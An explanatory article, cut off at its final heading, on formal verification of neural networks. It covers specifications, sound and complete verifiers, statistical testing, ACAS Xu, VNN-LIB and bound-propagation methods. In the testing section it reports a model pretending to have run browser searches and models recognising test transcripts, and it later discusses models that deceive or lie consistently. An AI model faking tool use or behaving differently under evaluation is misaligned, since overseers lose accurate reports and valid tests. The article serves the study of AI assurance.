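# The gap between neural networks and formally provable models, and what bridging it offers AI assurance

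## What neural networks, formal models and proofs are

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the function does well on a collection of examples. Such networks recognise speech, help steer cars and write text. In formal verification, an older branch of computer science, practitioners describe a system in mathematical language, as a formal model, and prove theorems about what the system will do, usually with a computer doing or checking the reasoning. Engineers have long applied formal verification to processor designs, compilers and flight software.

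The two fields meet in AI assurance, the work of establishing good grounds for relying on an AI system. People learn about a trained network mostly by running it on test cases. A theorem about a verified program holds for every input it covers, including inputs nobody has tried. Researchers would like equally strong theorems about networks, but these have been hard to obtain.

### Layers, weights and attention

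A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple function f, giving f(Ax + b). The next layer takes that output as its input. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without this nonlinearity, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one matrix multiplication and one addition. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function.

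The language models behind chatbots are mostly transformers, networks that process sequences of any length. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes the arithmetic. A program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A component called an "attention head" then uses three weight matrices to compute a query, a key and a value for each token. It scores the query at one position against the keys at the others, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. The network interleaves many such heads with ordinary layers and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A chatbot's answers vary between runs largely because the software around the network draws the next token at random from those probabilities.

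### An exact object with no explanation attached

A neural network is as exact as any program. Whoever has the file of weights knows every number in it and every operation the computer will perform. Networks, as Bollig puts it, "follow a precise sequence of instructions", and for ReLU networks an algorithm can in principle settle any requirement expressible in linear arithmetic. People often describe networks as fuzzy and formal models as exact, loosely meaning that nobody can sum up a network's behaviour in a crisp rule. This use of "fuzzy" is unrelated to fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

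So what is missing? Bollig gives two tiny networks of the same shape, each with two inputs and three ReLU units, that make it easy to see. One computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂. If x₁ is the larger input, the first term supplies the difference and the total is x₁; otherwise the first term is zero and the total is x₂. The network therefore returns the larger of its two inputs, for every pair of real numbers, and two sentences suffice to prove it. The other network computes

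0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07.

Given 3 and 2, the network returns 3.049; given 4 and 9, it returns 9.026; and given 4 and 93, it returns 92.79. These outputs are close to the larger input, so the network looks like an approximation of the same function. But it is always wrong when both inputs are negative. A ReLU unit never returns a negative number, and all three multipliers in front of the units are positive, so the output can never fall below 0.07. The larger of −5 and −3, for example, is −3. This argument is a simple example of formal verification, because it uses the weights to prove something about infinitely many inputs without running the network.

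Insertion sort, a routine for sorting a list, takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among the items already handled. After every step the handled items are in order, so after the last step the whole list is in order. This argument is no longer for ten million items than for ten, and anyone who reads the code can find it, because the programmer built the routine around it. Training a neural network, by contrast, keeps weights that score well on examples, without producing a similar argument that the network is correct.

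### Specifications, verifiers and certificates

A formal specification is a property stated in mathematical language, so that any given system either has it or doesn't. The specification for sorting is that the output must be in ascending order and must be a rearrangement of the input. Without the second condition, a routine that returned only zeros would pass. A specification for a neural network usually requires that every input meeting one condition produce an output meeting another, as in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023). The most studied example is local robustness, which requires that every input within a small distance ε of a particular input x\*, such as a photograph, receive the same label as x\*.

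A specification for the sloppy network might require the output to be within some tolerance t of the true maximum whenever both inputs are between 0 and 10. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, which divides this square of inputs into pieces on which the output is linear, and a linear function reaches its extremes at corners. Checking the corners shows that the largest error is 0.853, at the inputs 10 and 0, where the network returns 10.853. The specification is therefore true for t = 0.9 and false for t = 0.8.

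A verifier is a program that tries to reach such verdicts automatically. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, allow it to answer true, false or unknown. A *sound* verifier never reports that a false property is true, so it will never certify t = 0.8. A *complete* verifier always returns true or false, given enough time. It will prove the specification for t = 0.9 and find an input that violates it for t = 0.8. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They estimate the range of outputs crudely, and might return "unknown" for t = 0.9 because they estimated the worst error at 1.2. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) explains that an incomplete method may fail to prove a true property, but any proof it finds is valid.

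The literature does not use "sound" and "complete" uniformly. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it answers "true" whenever the property is true. By that definition, a non-exhaustive search for counterexamples that reports "true" when it finds none is complete, although it is unsound. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) applies the two words to the translation of a network into logical formulas. A sound translation captures all of the network's behaviour, and a complete one adds no behaviour that the network lacks.

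Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs, which is one reason to want a certificate. A certificate is a record of a proof that a second, simpler program, called a proof checker, can check without repeating the verifier's search. Someone who trusts the checker does not need to trust the verifier. For the true claim, t = 0.9, a certificate could list the pieces of the square and the error at each corner. For the false claim, t = 0.8, the pair (10, 0) is enough to disprove it, since anyone can confirm with a calculator that the pair breaks the specification.

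The claims about t are worst-case guarantees, meaning that they hold for every input in a stated set. An average-case guarantee is a proved bound on a model's average performance over a stated distribution of inputs. If every point of the square is equally likely, the sloppy network errs by more than 0.1 on 3.8% of inputs. That figure is an area that one can compute exactly, without sampling. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds of this kind on the accuracy of a small transformer trained to pick the largest of K numbers. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the verifier in this line of work takes the network's weights and an explanation of the network, and returns the bound.

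According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, worst-case guarantees are strong but hard to obtain, while probabilistic ones are more feasible for complex systems. However, probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the inputs that may fail in practice.

### What testing alone can support

Suppose a tester runs a system n times on independently drawn inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So with 95% confidence the failure rate is at most about 3/n, meaning that any higher rate would produce a failure-free run less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering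 and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. For example, 300 operations without a complication are compatible with a true complication rate of 1%.

With t = 0.8, the sloppy network violates its specification on about one in 5,300 points of the square. A thousand random tests will find no failures about 83% of the time. The tester can then use the rule to conclude, correctly, that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but not that the specification holds. The rule also covers only inputs drawn the same way as the tests, so tests on numbers between 0 and 10 don't reveal that the network fails on every pair of negative numbers.

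Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. Ruling out a 1% rate of harmful answers takes 299 prompts with no harmful answers, and ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate takes about three million. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers is hardly any evidence about whether a model does harm once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, because it multiplies the odds in favour of the worse rate by 0.77.

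Even a very large sample helps only if it resembles real use, which is difficult to arrange. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour. Their forecasts tracked the later rates well overall. But GPT-5.4 sometimes used the browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, and they forecast 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. The main cause appears to have been a mismatch between the simulated environment and the real one, which no formula for sampling error can detect. Hand-built tests have the further weakness that a model may recognise them and behave differently. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real traffic, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts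 in every category of traditional test as tests, against 5.4% of real conversations.

Testing may miss rare failures entirely. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about one in ten. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, measures how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and extrapolates successfully across up to three orders of magnitude. The result is a forecast, not a bound. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) does bound the chance that the next session will bring a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. Testers may check this bound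 after every run and stop when it is low enough, whereas the 3/n rule assumes that they fixed n beforehand. But the inputs must still be drawn independently from the distribution of real use, or from a different one whose relation to real use the testers know well enough to correct for.

### Three parts of the gap

With a proof, conclusions about a network would not depend on which inputs happened to be tested. There are three separate obstacles to such a proof, and solving one does not solve the other two.

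People often can't formally specify the property they want a neural network to have. Bollig gives the example of an animal classifier, which should label a dog as a dog, although nobody can define mathematically which grids of pixels show a dog. With such a definition, the network would hardly be needed. *Science of Safe AI* states more generally that properties concerning meaning typically have no analytical form. Verifiers therefore check substitutes such as local robustness, which a classifier can satisfy perfectly by labeling every picture "cat".

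Even when the property is clear, a short explanation of the network's behaviour may not be available. The sloppy network was easy to check because its three ReLU units have at most eight on-off patterns. Each further unit can double that number, and 300 units allow more patterns than there are atoms in the observable universe. The proof for insertion sort avoids this growth because a single argument covers all lists. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on their small transformers and found that shorter proofs seem to require a better understanding of how the network works. Researchers mostly lack that understanding for large networks.

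The network in the theorem may also differ from the network that runs. Proofs usually concern a function on real numbers, while computers round in ways that depend on the hardware and the order of operations. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can therefore be sound for the real-number function but wrong about the network that runs. For the sloppy network with t = 0.9, the discrepancy is harmless because the true worst error, 0.853, is well below t. With t = 0.853, the specification is still true in exact arithmetic, but an error in the last digit could make it false on a computer.

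## Which wanted properties can be written as specifications

A proof supports only the exact statement proved, so a system with a flawless proof can still fail at something people care about if the statement leaves it out. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that good specifications are hard to write even in fields where formal verification has succeeded, and argues that AI makes them harder to write. How much harder depends on the property. A few inequalities can specify a rule about the positions of two aircraft, but nobody knows how to write "does not deceive the user" as a formal specification.

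### A rule for avoiding aircraft

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, was designed around a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a proposed replacement made up of 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to one's own, and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

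Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. The third concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. In full, it requires that for every input with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 feet, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians, ψ ≥ 3.10 radians, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960 feet per second,

the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five.

Every term here is a measurable quantity with a unit, so an aviation engineer who knows nothing about neural networks can judge whether the rule is sensible. A counterexample would be five numbers within these ranges for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score, and anyone could confirm it by running the network once. The property holds for all 42 networks it applies to. It exempts the three networks for which the last advice was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last at least another minute.

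The rule is still far from ensuring that the aircraft do not collide, because a network that advised turning towards the intruder would satisfy it. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in at most 0.93 seconds. In that time a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. The rule also covers only about one part in 40 million of the network's input space, measured by volume.

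A specification can also be wrong. The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks to which it applies, but the behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. A violation of the eighth property was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the lookup table, and the remedy was to retrain the network. A counterexample proves that the network and the specification conflict, but people must decide which to change.

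### Local robustness of an image classifier

If N(x) is the label that a network gives to image x, local robustness at a photograph x\* with radius ε is the statement

for every x, if ‖x − x\*‖∞ ≤ ε, then N(x) = N(x\*).

The expression ‖x − x\*‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. A counterexample is an altered image within the radius that gets a different label. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that networks cannot learn this property from data alone, because it concerns images that are not in the data.

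The formula doesn't include the correct label. Suppose x\* shows a stop sign, but the network labels it and every image within the radius "speed limit". The network is then locally robust at x\*, and the proof guarantees that it is wrong throughout the neighbourhood, assuming that such small changes don't turn a stop sign into something else. The usual fix is to replace N(x\*) with a label supplied by a person. The specification then covers correctness, but only around photographs that someone has already labelled.

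*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) criticises those small neighbourhoods for containing only the reference image plus noise. A photograph of the same stop sign taken one step to the left falls outside the neighbourhood, because many of its pixels differ by large amounts. Ideally, the specification would cover all the images the camera will capture in use. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so people approximate it with small regions around the training images.

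A specification also can't simply require that small changes never alter the label of any input, because any classifier that uses at least two labels will give different labels to some almost identical inputs. For example, if a picture of a dog is changed into a picture of a cat in tiny steps, the label switches at some step. Katz and colleagues therefore define global robustness by how far the output scores may move, rather than by the label. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a newer variant that exempts inputs close to the boundary between two labels.

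Even a genuine violation of a specification may not matter much. *DeepSafe* (2017) reports robustness failures in one of the ACAS Xu networks, but experts on the system dismissed them as unimportant border cases.

### "Recognises every pedestrian"

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts with the dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. Changing the definition to "person" would include them, but a verifier would still need a condition on pixels.

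A specification could give only a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian, such as having a head, a torso, arms and legs in a certain arrangement. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) finds that logic can express such a condition exactly, but only in terms of "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". The paper calls this a grounding problem and suggests specification languages better suited to images, such as deformable part models, which describe an object as parts in a flexible arrangement. But a part model is itself a detector that makes mistakes, so a proof based on it would show only that two detectors agree.

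People can formalise pedestrian detection only for a list of labelled photographs and the images that differ slightly from them. The resulting specification leaves out all other pedestrians. Pictures of pedestrians that the network misses certainly exist, and a person who sees one will usually recognise the failure at once. A verifier cannot search for such pictures, because it would first need a rule for deciding whether an arbitrary grid of pixels shows a pedestrian.

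### "Does not deceive the user"

Even someone who has read the whole conversation may be unable to tell whether it is a counterexample to the claim that a model does not deceive its users. Whether a reply deceives depends on what is true, what the model internally represents as true, and what the user comes to believe. On many accounts, it also depends on whether the model aimed to produce that belief. None of these is a condition on the model's input and output tokens.

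Narrow substitutes are possible. To catch the sham searches that Williams and colleagues counted, a rule could require the log to contain a search whenever a reply reports one. The condition on the log is exact, but "reports a search" is a condition on English sentences and has the same grounding problem as "leg". A model could also obey the rule and misreport what the search found.

Another substitute is consistency. For a fixed list of statements, one could require that the probabilities a model gives to each statement and to its negation add up to 1. This is easy to write as a formula, and any statement for which the sum isn't 1 is a counterexample, but a model that lies consistently would still meet the requirement.

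### The argument that learned systems have no specification

These cases suggest a general argument against verifying neural networks:

1. Developers train a network when they have examples of a task but no algorithm for it.
2. A specification precise enough to verify the network would itself provide an algorithm.
3. Formal verification needs a specification.
4. Therefore developers use networks exactly where formal verification is impossible.

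Cordeiro and colleagues describe the first premise as the traditional consensus about machine learning, but they do not accept the sharp division it implies. The second premise generalises Bollig's remark that if we could define "dog", we would not need the animal classifier. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* calls this predicament a "chicken-egg problem".

ACAS Xu is an exception to the first premise. Its designers already had an algorithm, the lookup table, and wanted a network because it was smaller. The second premise is mistaken because being able to check an answer doesn't mean being able to find one. "The two outputs are whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is the input" fully specifies the task of factoring a number but doesn't provide a fast way to do it. Likewise, "the car stays on the road" is easy to state, whether or not anyone can program the steering by hand.

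The argument is much stronger for vision and language, where the specification would have to define the concept the network was trained to learn. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, presents a specification language of the same name and concedes that its method does not easily apply to either field, because both lack clear criteria of correctness. But even there, verification needs only *some* specification, which may be much weaker than full correctness and can be obtained in several ways.

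The simplest approach is to specify only part of the behaviour, as the ACAS Xu properties do, but this leaves the network unconstrained outside the stated input ranges. *AutoSpec* (2024) adds that property sets written by human experts are often loose and can contain errors.

A second approach compares the network's outputs with one another, so nobody has to define the right answer. Monotonicity requires that raising a certain input never lower the output; for example, a higher income should never reduce a credit score. Bollig formalises fairness as the requirement that two applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, get the same decision. A counterexample to either property is a pair of inputs. These properties can expose real faults, but a network that refuses every loan is monotone and fair in this sense. The fairness formula also allows a network to use a postcode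 that closely tracks ethnicity, unless the specification lists the postcode as sensitive too. Bollig's formula for equivalence avoids the trivial solution by requiring two networks to give the same label on every input in a set. An engineer who proves equivalence can replace a large network with a small one, but the small one will repeat the large one's mistakes on those inputs.

A specification can also use another network to supply the missing concept. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind from an annual competition for neural network verifiers. A generator network takes a distance and some random numbers, and draws a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network then processes the image. A verifier can treat the two as one network with five inputs, so "every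 image of a vehicle between these distances" becomes a range of numbers. This is a large improvement on specifications that cover only noise around single photographs. But the theorem covers only the images that the generator draws, and testing is needed to check whether they resemble what a real camera records.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* instead defines a region as all inputs that produce a certain pattern of active and inactive units in the network being examined. The pattern is learned from reference images. Such a region can be much larger than a noise neighbourhood, but it is hard to tell which images belong to it.

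Finally, a program may draft the specification for people to review. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extracted properties from an ACAS Xu network, and domain experts validated them. Such a property describes what the network already does, and it becomes a requirement when experts judge that the network *should* do it. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) starts from older algorithms that experts trust, groups their behaviour into common patterns, and turns the patterns into specifications for networks that manage video quality and internet congestion. These specifications revealed previously unknown weaknesses in the networks tested, but they could also contain errors carried over from the trusted algorithms. *AutoSpec* learns specifications from data, and found a model that predicted a sharp fall in throughput where the trend pointed to a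 steady rise.

More capable AI models could greatly reduce the work of writing specifications, but reviewers must still be able to read the result and notice what is missing. That is realistic for a rule stated in feet and radians. An AI drafting a specification for "pedestrian" would have the same problem as a human, because neither has the vocabulary to define it.

### The embedding gap

Even a rule in feet or metres is not yet a rule about a neural network, which works on lists of numbers without units. Daggitt and colleagues describe the arrangement in general terms. An embedding function e converts quantities in the world into the network's inputs, the network f does its work, and an unembedding function u converts the outputs back. The surrounding program therefore uses the combination u(f(e(·))). A proof about the whole system splits into three parts:

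- The system is safe if the combination u(f(e(·))) has a certain property Φ, stated in real-world units.
- The combination has Φ if the network alone has a property Ξ, stated over its input and output numbers.
- The network f has Ξ.

Interactive theorem provers, in which a person builds a proof with the computer's help, suit the first part. Verifiers for neural networks can handle the last part. Neither kind of tool is good at the middle part, and Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for it the embedding gap.

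One example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a changing crosswind. A network reads the current and previous measurements of the car's distance from the centre line and adjusts the sideways velocity. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor errs by at most 0.25 metres. The proof uses a mathematical model of the car and the wind, and it requires the network's output y to meet one condition. Whenever the current reading p and the previous reading q are both between −3.25 and 3.25, y + 2p − q must lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. The figure 3.25 is half the width of the road plus the maximum sensor error.

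The embedding converts readings between −4 and 4 metres into numbers between 0 and 1, so the network's first input is x₀ = (p + 4)/8 and its second is x₁ = (q + 4)/8. The limits ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Substituting p = 8x₀ − 4 and q = 8x₁ − 4 turns y + 2p − q into y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. A violation therefore needs inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625 for which

16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75, or 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25.

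If a verifier shows that no such inputs exist, the network has the required property. But even someone who knows about roads couldn't tell from 2.75 and 5.25 whether those numbers are right. If a programmer made a mistake in the conversion, or if the car's software scaled its readings differently, the theorem about x₀ and x₁ would still be true, but the car could leave the road.

In Vehicle, the user writes the rule once, in metres, together with the embedding, and a compiler works out the inequalities. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. Vehicle can also export a verified property to Agda, an interactive theorem prover. Daggitt and colleagues used Agda to complete the proof about the car, though they describe the example as a toy.

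*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a compiler that turns all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about half a second. The method works when the compiler can solve for the real-world quantities in terms of the network's inputs. A change of units is easy to invert, but no one has a formula for how a street becomes the grid of pixels that a pedestrian detector takes as input.

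### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

Such a compiler writes its queries in VNN-LIB, the standard language for giving properties to neural network verifiers. The network comes in a separate file, in the ONNX format. A VNN-LIB query describes a violation of the property, as the two inequalities for the car do, and the property holds if no input satisfies that description.

In version 1.0, a query could refer to only one network, with one input list and one output list. Monotonicity compares two runs of the same network, so to verify it users had to merge two copies into one file, which was no longer the file they deployed. Version 1.0 also had no formal definition of its grammar or meaning, and different tools accepted incompatible variants. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the one-line robustness formula took a couple of thousand lines to write for an image of under 800 pixels.

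*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory of the new version. A query can now name several networks. It can declare that two of them are the same network, as monotonicity and global robustness require, or that they share a structure but have different weights, which helps compare a network before and after retraining. A network may have several outputs and several inputs, such as an image and data about it, and a query can constrain values in the hidden layers.

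Version 2.0 also makes users state the type of number. A type such as "float32" makes the query about the rounded arithmetic that computers perform. By choosing "real", the user explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it runs. Roy and colleagues give every query an exact mathematical meaning, but that meaning depends on a definition of what the network file computes, which someone has to supply because ONNX still has no formal definition.

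Some properties still cannot be specified. Every query has the form "is there an input such that…", which excludes properties that combine "for every" with "there exists", such as every possible output being produced by some input. A richer language for relating numbers also does not define "pedestrian", which a property about pedestrians would require.

VNN-COMP adopted version 2.0 in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions, and that the tools could handle most of the 2.0 files. Four benchmarks in the extended track existed only in version 2.0, including one on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

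The 2026 rules also tightened the definition of a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that met the description of a violation only to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Now the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

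## Proving properties directly from the weights

Once someone has written a property as a query, the verifier has to determine whether any input satisfies the condition P but produces an output that violates the condition Q. If such an input exists, the verifier can report it; otherwise, it has to prove from the weights that none exists.

### One small network, three bounds

Take a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, two ReLU units and one output:

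h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the specification requires y ≤ 2.5. The query then asks for a point of the square at which y is greater than 2.5.

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity in the network, layer by layer. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same bounds hold for h₂, so y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is correct but too loose to settle the query. It is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1), while h₂ reaches 2 only at (1, −1). Interval arithmetic doesn't track which inputs produce each maximum, so it adds the two as if one input could produce both.

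A linear relaxation keeps more of that information. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never exceeds z/2 + 1, the straight line joining the two ends of its graph. Putting the line in place of each unit gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The x₂ terms cancel and x₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still not tight enough.

The exact answer comes from splitting both units into their on and off cases:

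- With both units on, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- With only h₁ on, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- With only h₂ on, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2.
- With both units off, y = 0.

The true maximum is therefore 2, so the specification holds. A stricter specification, y ≤ 1.5, would fail at (1, 1).

### Bound propagation

CROWN, a widely used algorithm, applies the linear calculation to networks with many layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set out the general formulas. If a unit's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

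λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN starts at the output, replaces each unit with one of these lines, and works back through the layers until it has a bound that is a linear function of the network's inputs. The maximum of a linear function over a box of inputs is easy to read off.

Any slope λ from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, but a poor choice makes the bound looser. In the two-unit network, λ = 1 gives y ≥ 2x₁, so the verifier can only prove that y is at least −2. With λ = 0 the bound is y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training improves a network's weights.

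### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and compute new bounds for each, which are usually tighter. It splits a case again only if the new bound is still too loose. In the example, a verifier might first split on whether h₁ is on or off. If h₁ is off, y equals h₂, which is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 and therefore at most 2, so this case needs no further splitting. If h₁ is on, the relaxation still allows y to reach 3, so the verifier splits on h₂ as well and gets an upper bound of 2 in both cases. It has examined three final cases instead of four. The saving is trivial here, but in a network with 100 undecided units, one sufficiently tight bound after ten splits avoids checking 2⁹⁰ combinations separately.

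A verifier can also divide the input region into parts and compute new relaxation lines for each. This gives y ≤ 1.34 when x₁ is between −1 and 0, y ≤ 1.8 when it is between 0 and 0.5, and y ≤ 2.4 when it is between 0.5 and 1. All three bounds are below 2.5, which completes the proof without splitting any units. This approach suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five, but is impractical for images with thousands of pixels.

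The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these methods. The inputs in each case satisfy an extra inequality, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 when h₁ is on. The β part adds a multiple of that inequality to the bound and tunes the multiplier, which avoids solving a separate optimisation problem for each case. A graphics processor can then bound thousands of cases at once.

### Exact solvers

Older exact methods hand the whole query to a general-purpose solver. For integer programming, the engineer gives each undecided unit a switch a that must be 0 or 1. With z between −2 and 2, four inequalities describe the unit h = ReLU(z):

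h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. If the solver temporarily lets a take fractional values, averaging the last two inequalities gives h ≤ z/2 + 1, the same line as before. Integer programming is therefore also a form of branch and bound, and α,β-CROWN still uses it for smaller networks.

SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built for the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It let some units temporarily hold values that violated h = ReLU(z), repaired them one by one, and split a unit into cases only when the repairs kept failing. NeuralSAT, a current tool, uses another technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of on and off states is impossible,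 it records the combination and skips every later case containing it. If it were searching for y > 2.5 in the example, it could record that h₁ cannot be off.

### Why the cost explodes

A unit whose input is always positive or always negative needs no splitting. The input to any other unit can take either sign, so n such units allow up to 2ⁿ cases.

Clever algorithms can skip most of these cases for many networks, but probably not for all. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by translating 3-SAT, a famous hard problem, into questions about networks. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero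 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be zero rules out intermediate values. An input that makes all these expressions zero is a solution to the 3-SAT problem. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody has found an algorithm that can.

The theorem concerns the worst case. The annual VNN-COMP competition includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four of the thirteen tools in 2026 solved all of them.

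Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function, and nothing in training favors the versions that are easier to verify. Suppose a unit's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The unit is always on, so it outputs z. The expression ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2 also equals z, but both of its units are undecided. Another competition benchmark, ReluSplitter, uses this general idea to turn networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify.

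The problem can be harder for other kinds of network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that it is at least as hard with smooth activation functions as with ReLU. Recurrent networks process sequences of any length by feeding their state back into themselves. Bollig presents a proof that whether such a network accepts any input at all is undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer the question for every network.

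### Why loose bounds get worse with depth

Suppose two layers without ReLUs each compute the sum and difference of their two inputs. If the first layer's inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1, the second layer's outputs are 2x₁ and 2x₂, which lie between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin show for the sum, because it treats the two intermediate values as independent. The computed range is twice as wide as the true one, and each further pair of layers doubles that ratio. After ten layers, the true range is −32 to 32, but the computed range is −1,024 to 1,024.

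A wide interval in a ReLU network also leaves more units undecided and makes the relaxation of each undecided unit cruder. The upper line overestimates ReLU by at most 1 when inputs range from −2 to 2, but by as much as 2 when they range from −4 to 4. The looser result then becomes the input to the next layer.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to spread a verifier's work over two graphics processors. To limit communication between the processors, they replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with looser ones from interval arithmetic. For a network with two layers of 256 units, the final bounds agreed with the originals to within a ten-millionth. With four layers they differed by up to 5.6, and with six layers by up to 792. All the bounds were still sound, but a verifier can prove almost nothing with bounds that loose.

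Memory is a separate limit. The weights of one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take about 4 gigabytes, and CROWN needs other large matrices as well. Storing half the weights on each processor and assembling each layer only when needed cut peak memory by 34–39% and left every bound bit-for-bit identical. However, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the adjustable slopes took more memory than the weights during branch and bound.

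### Training networks to be verifiable

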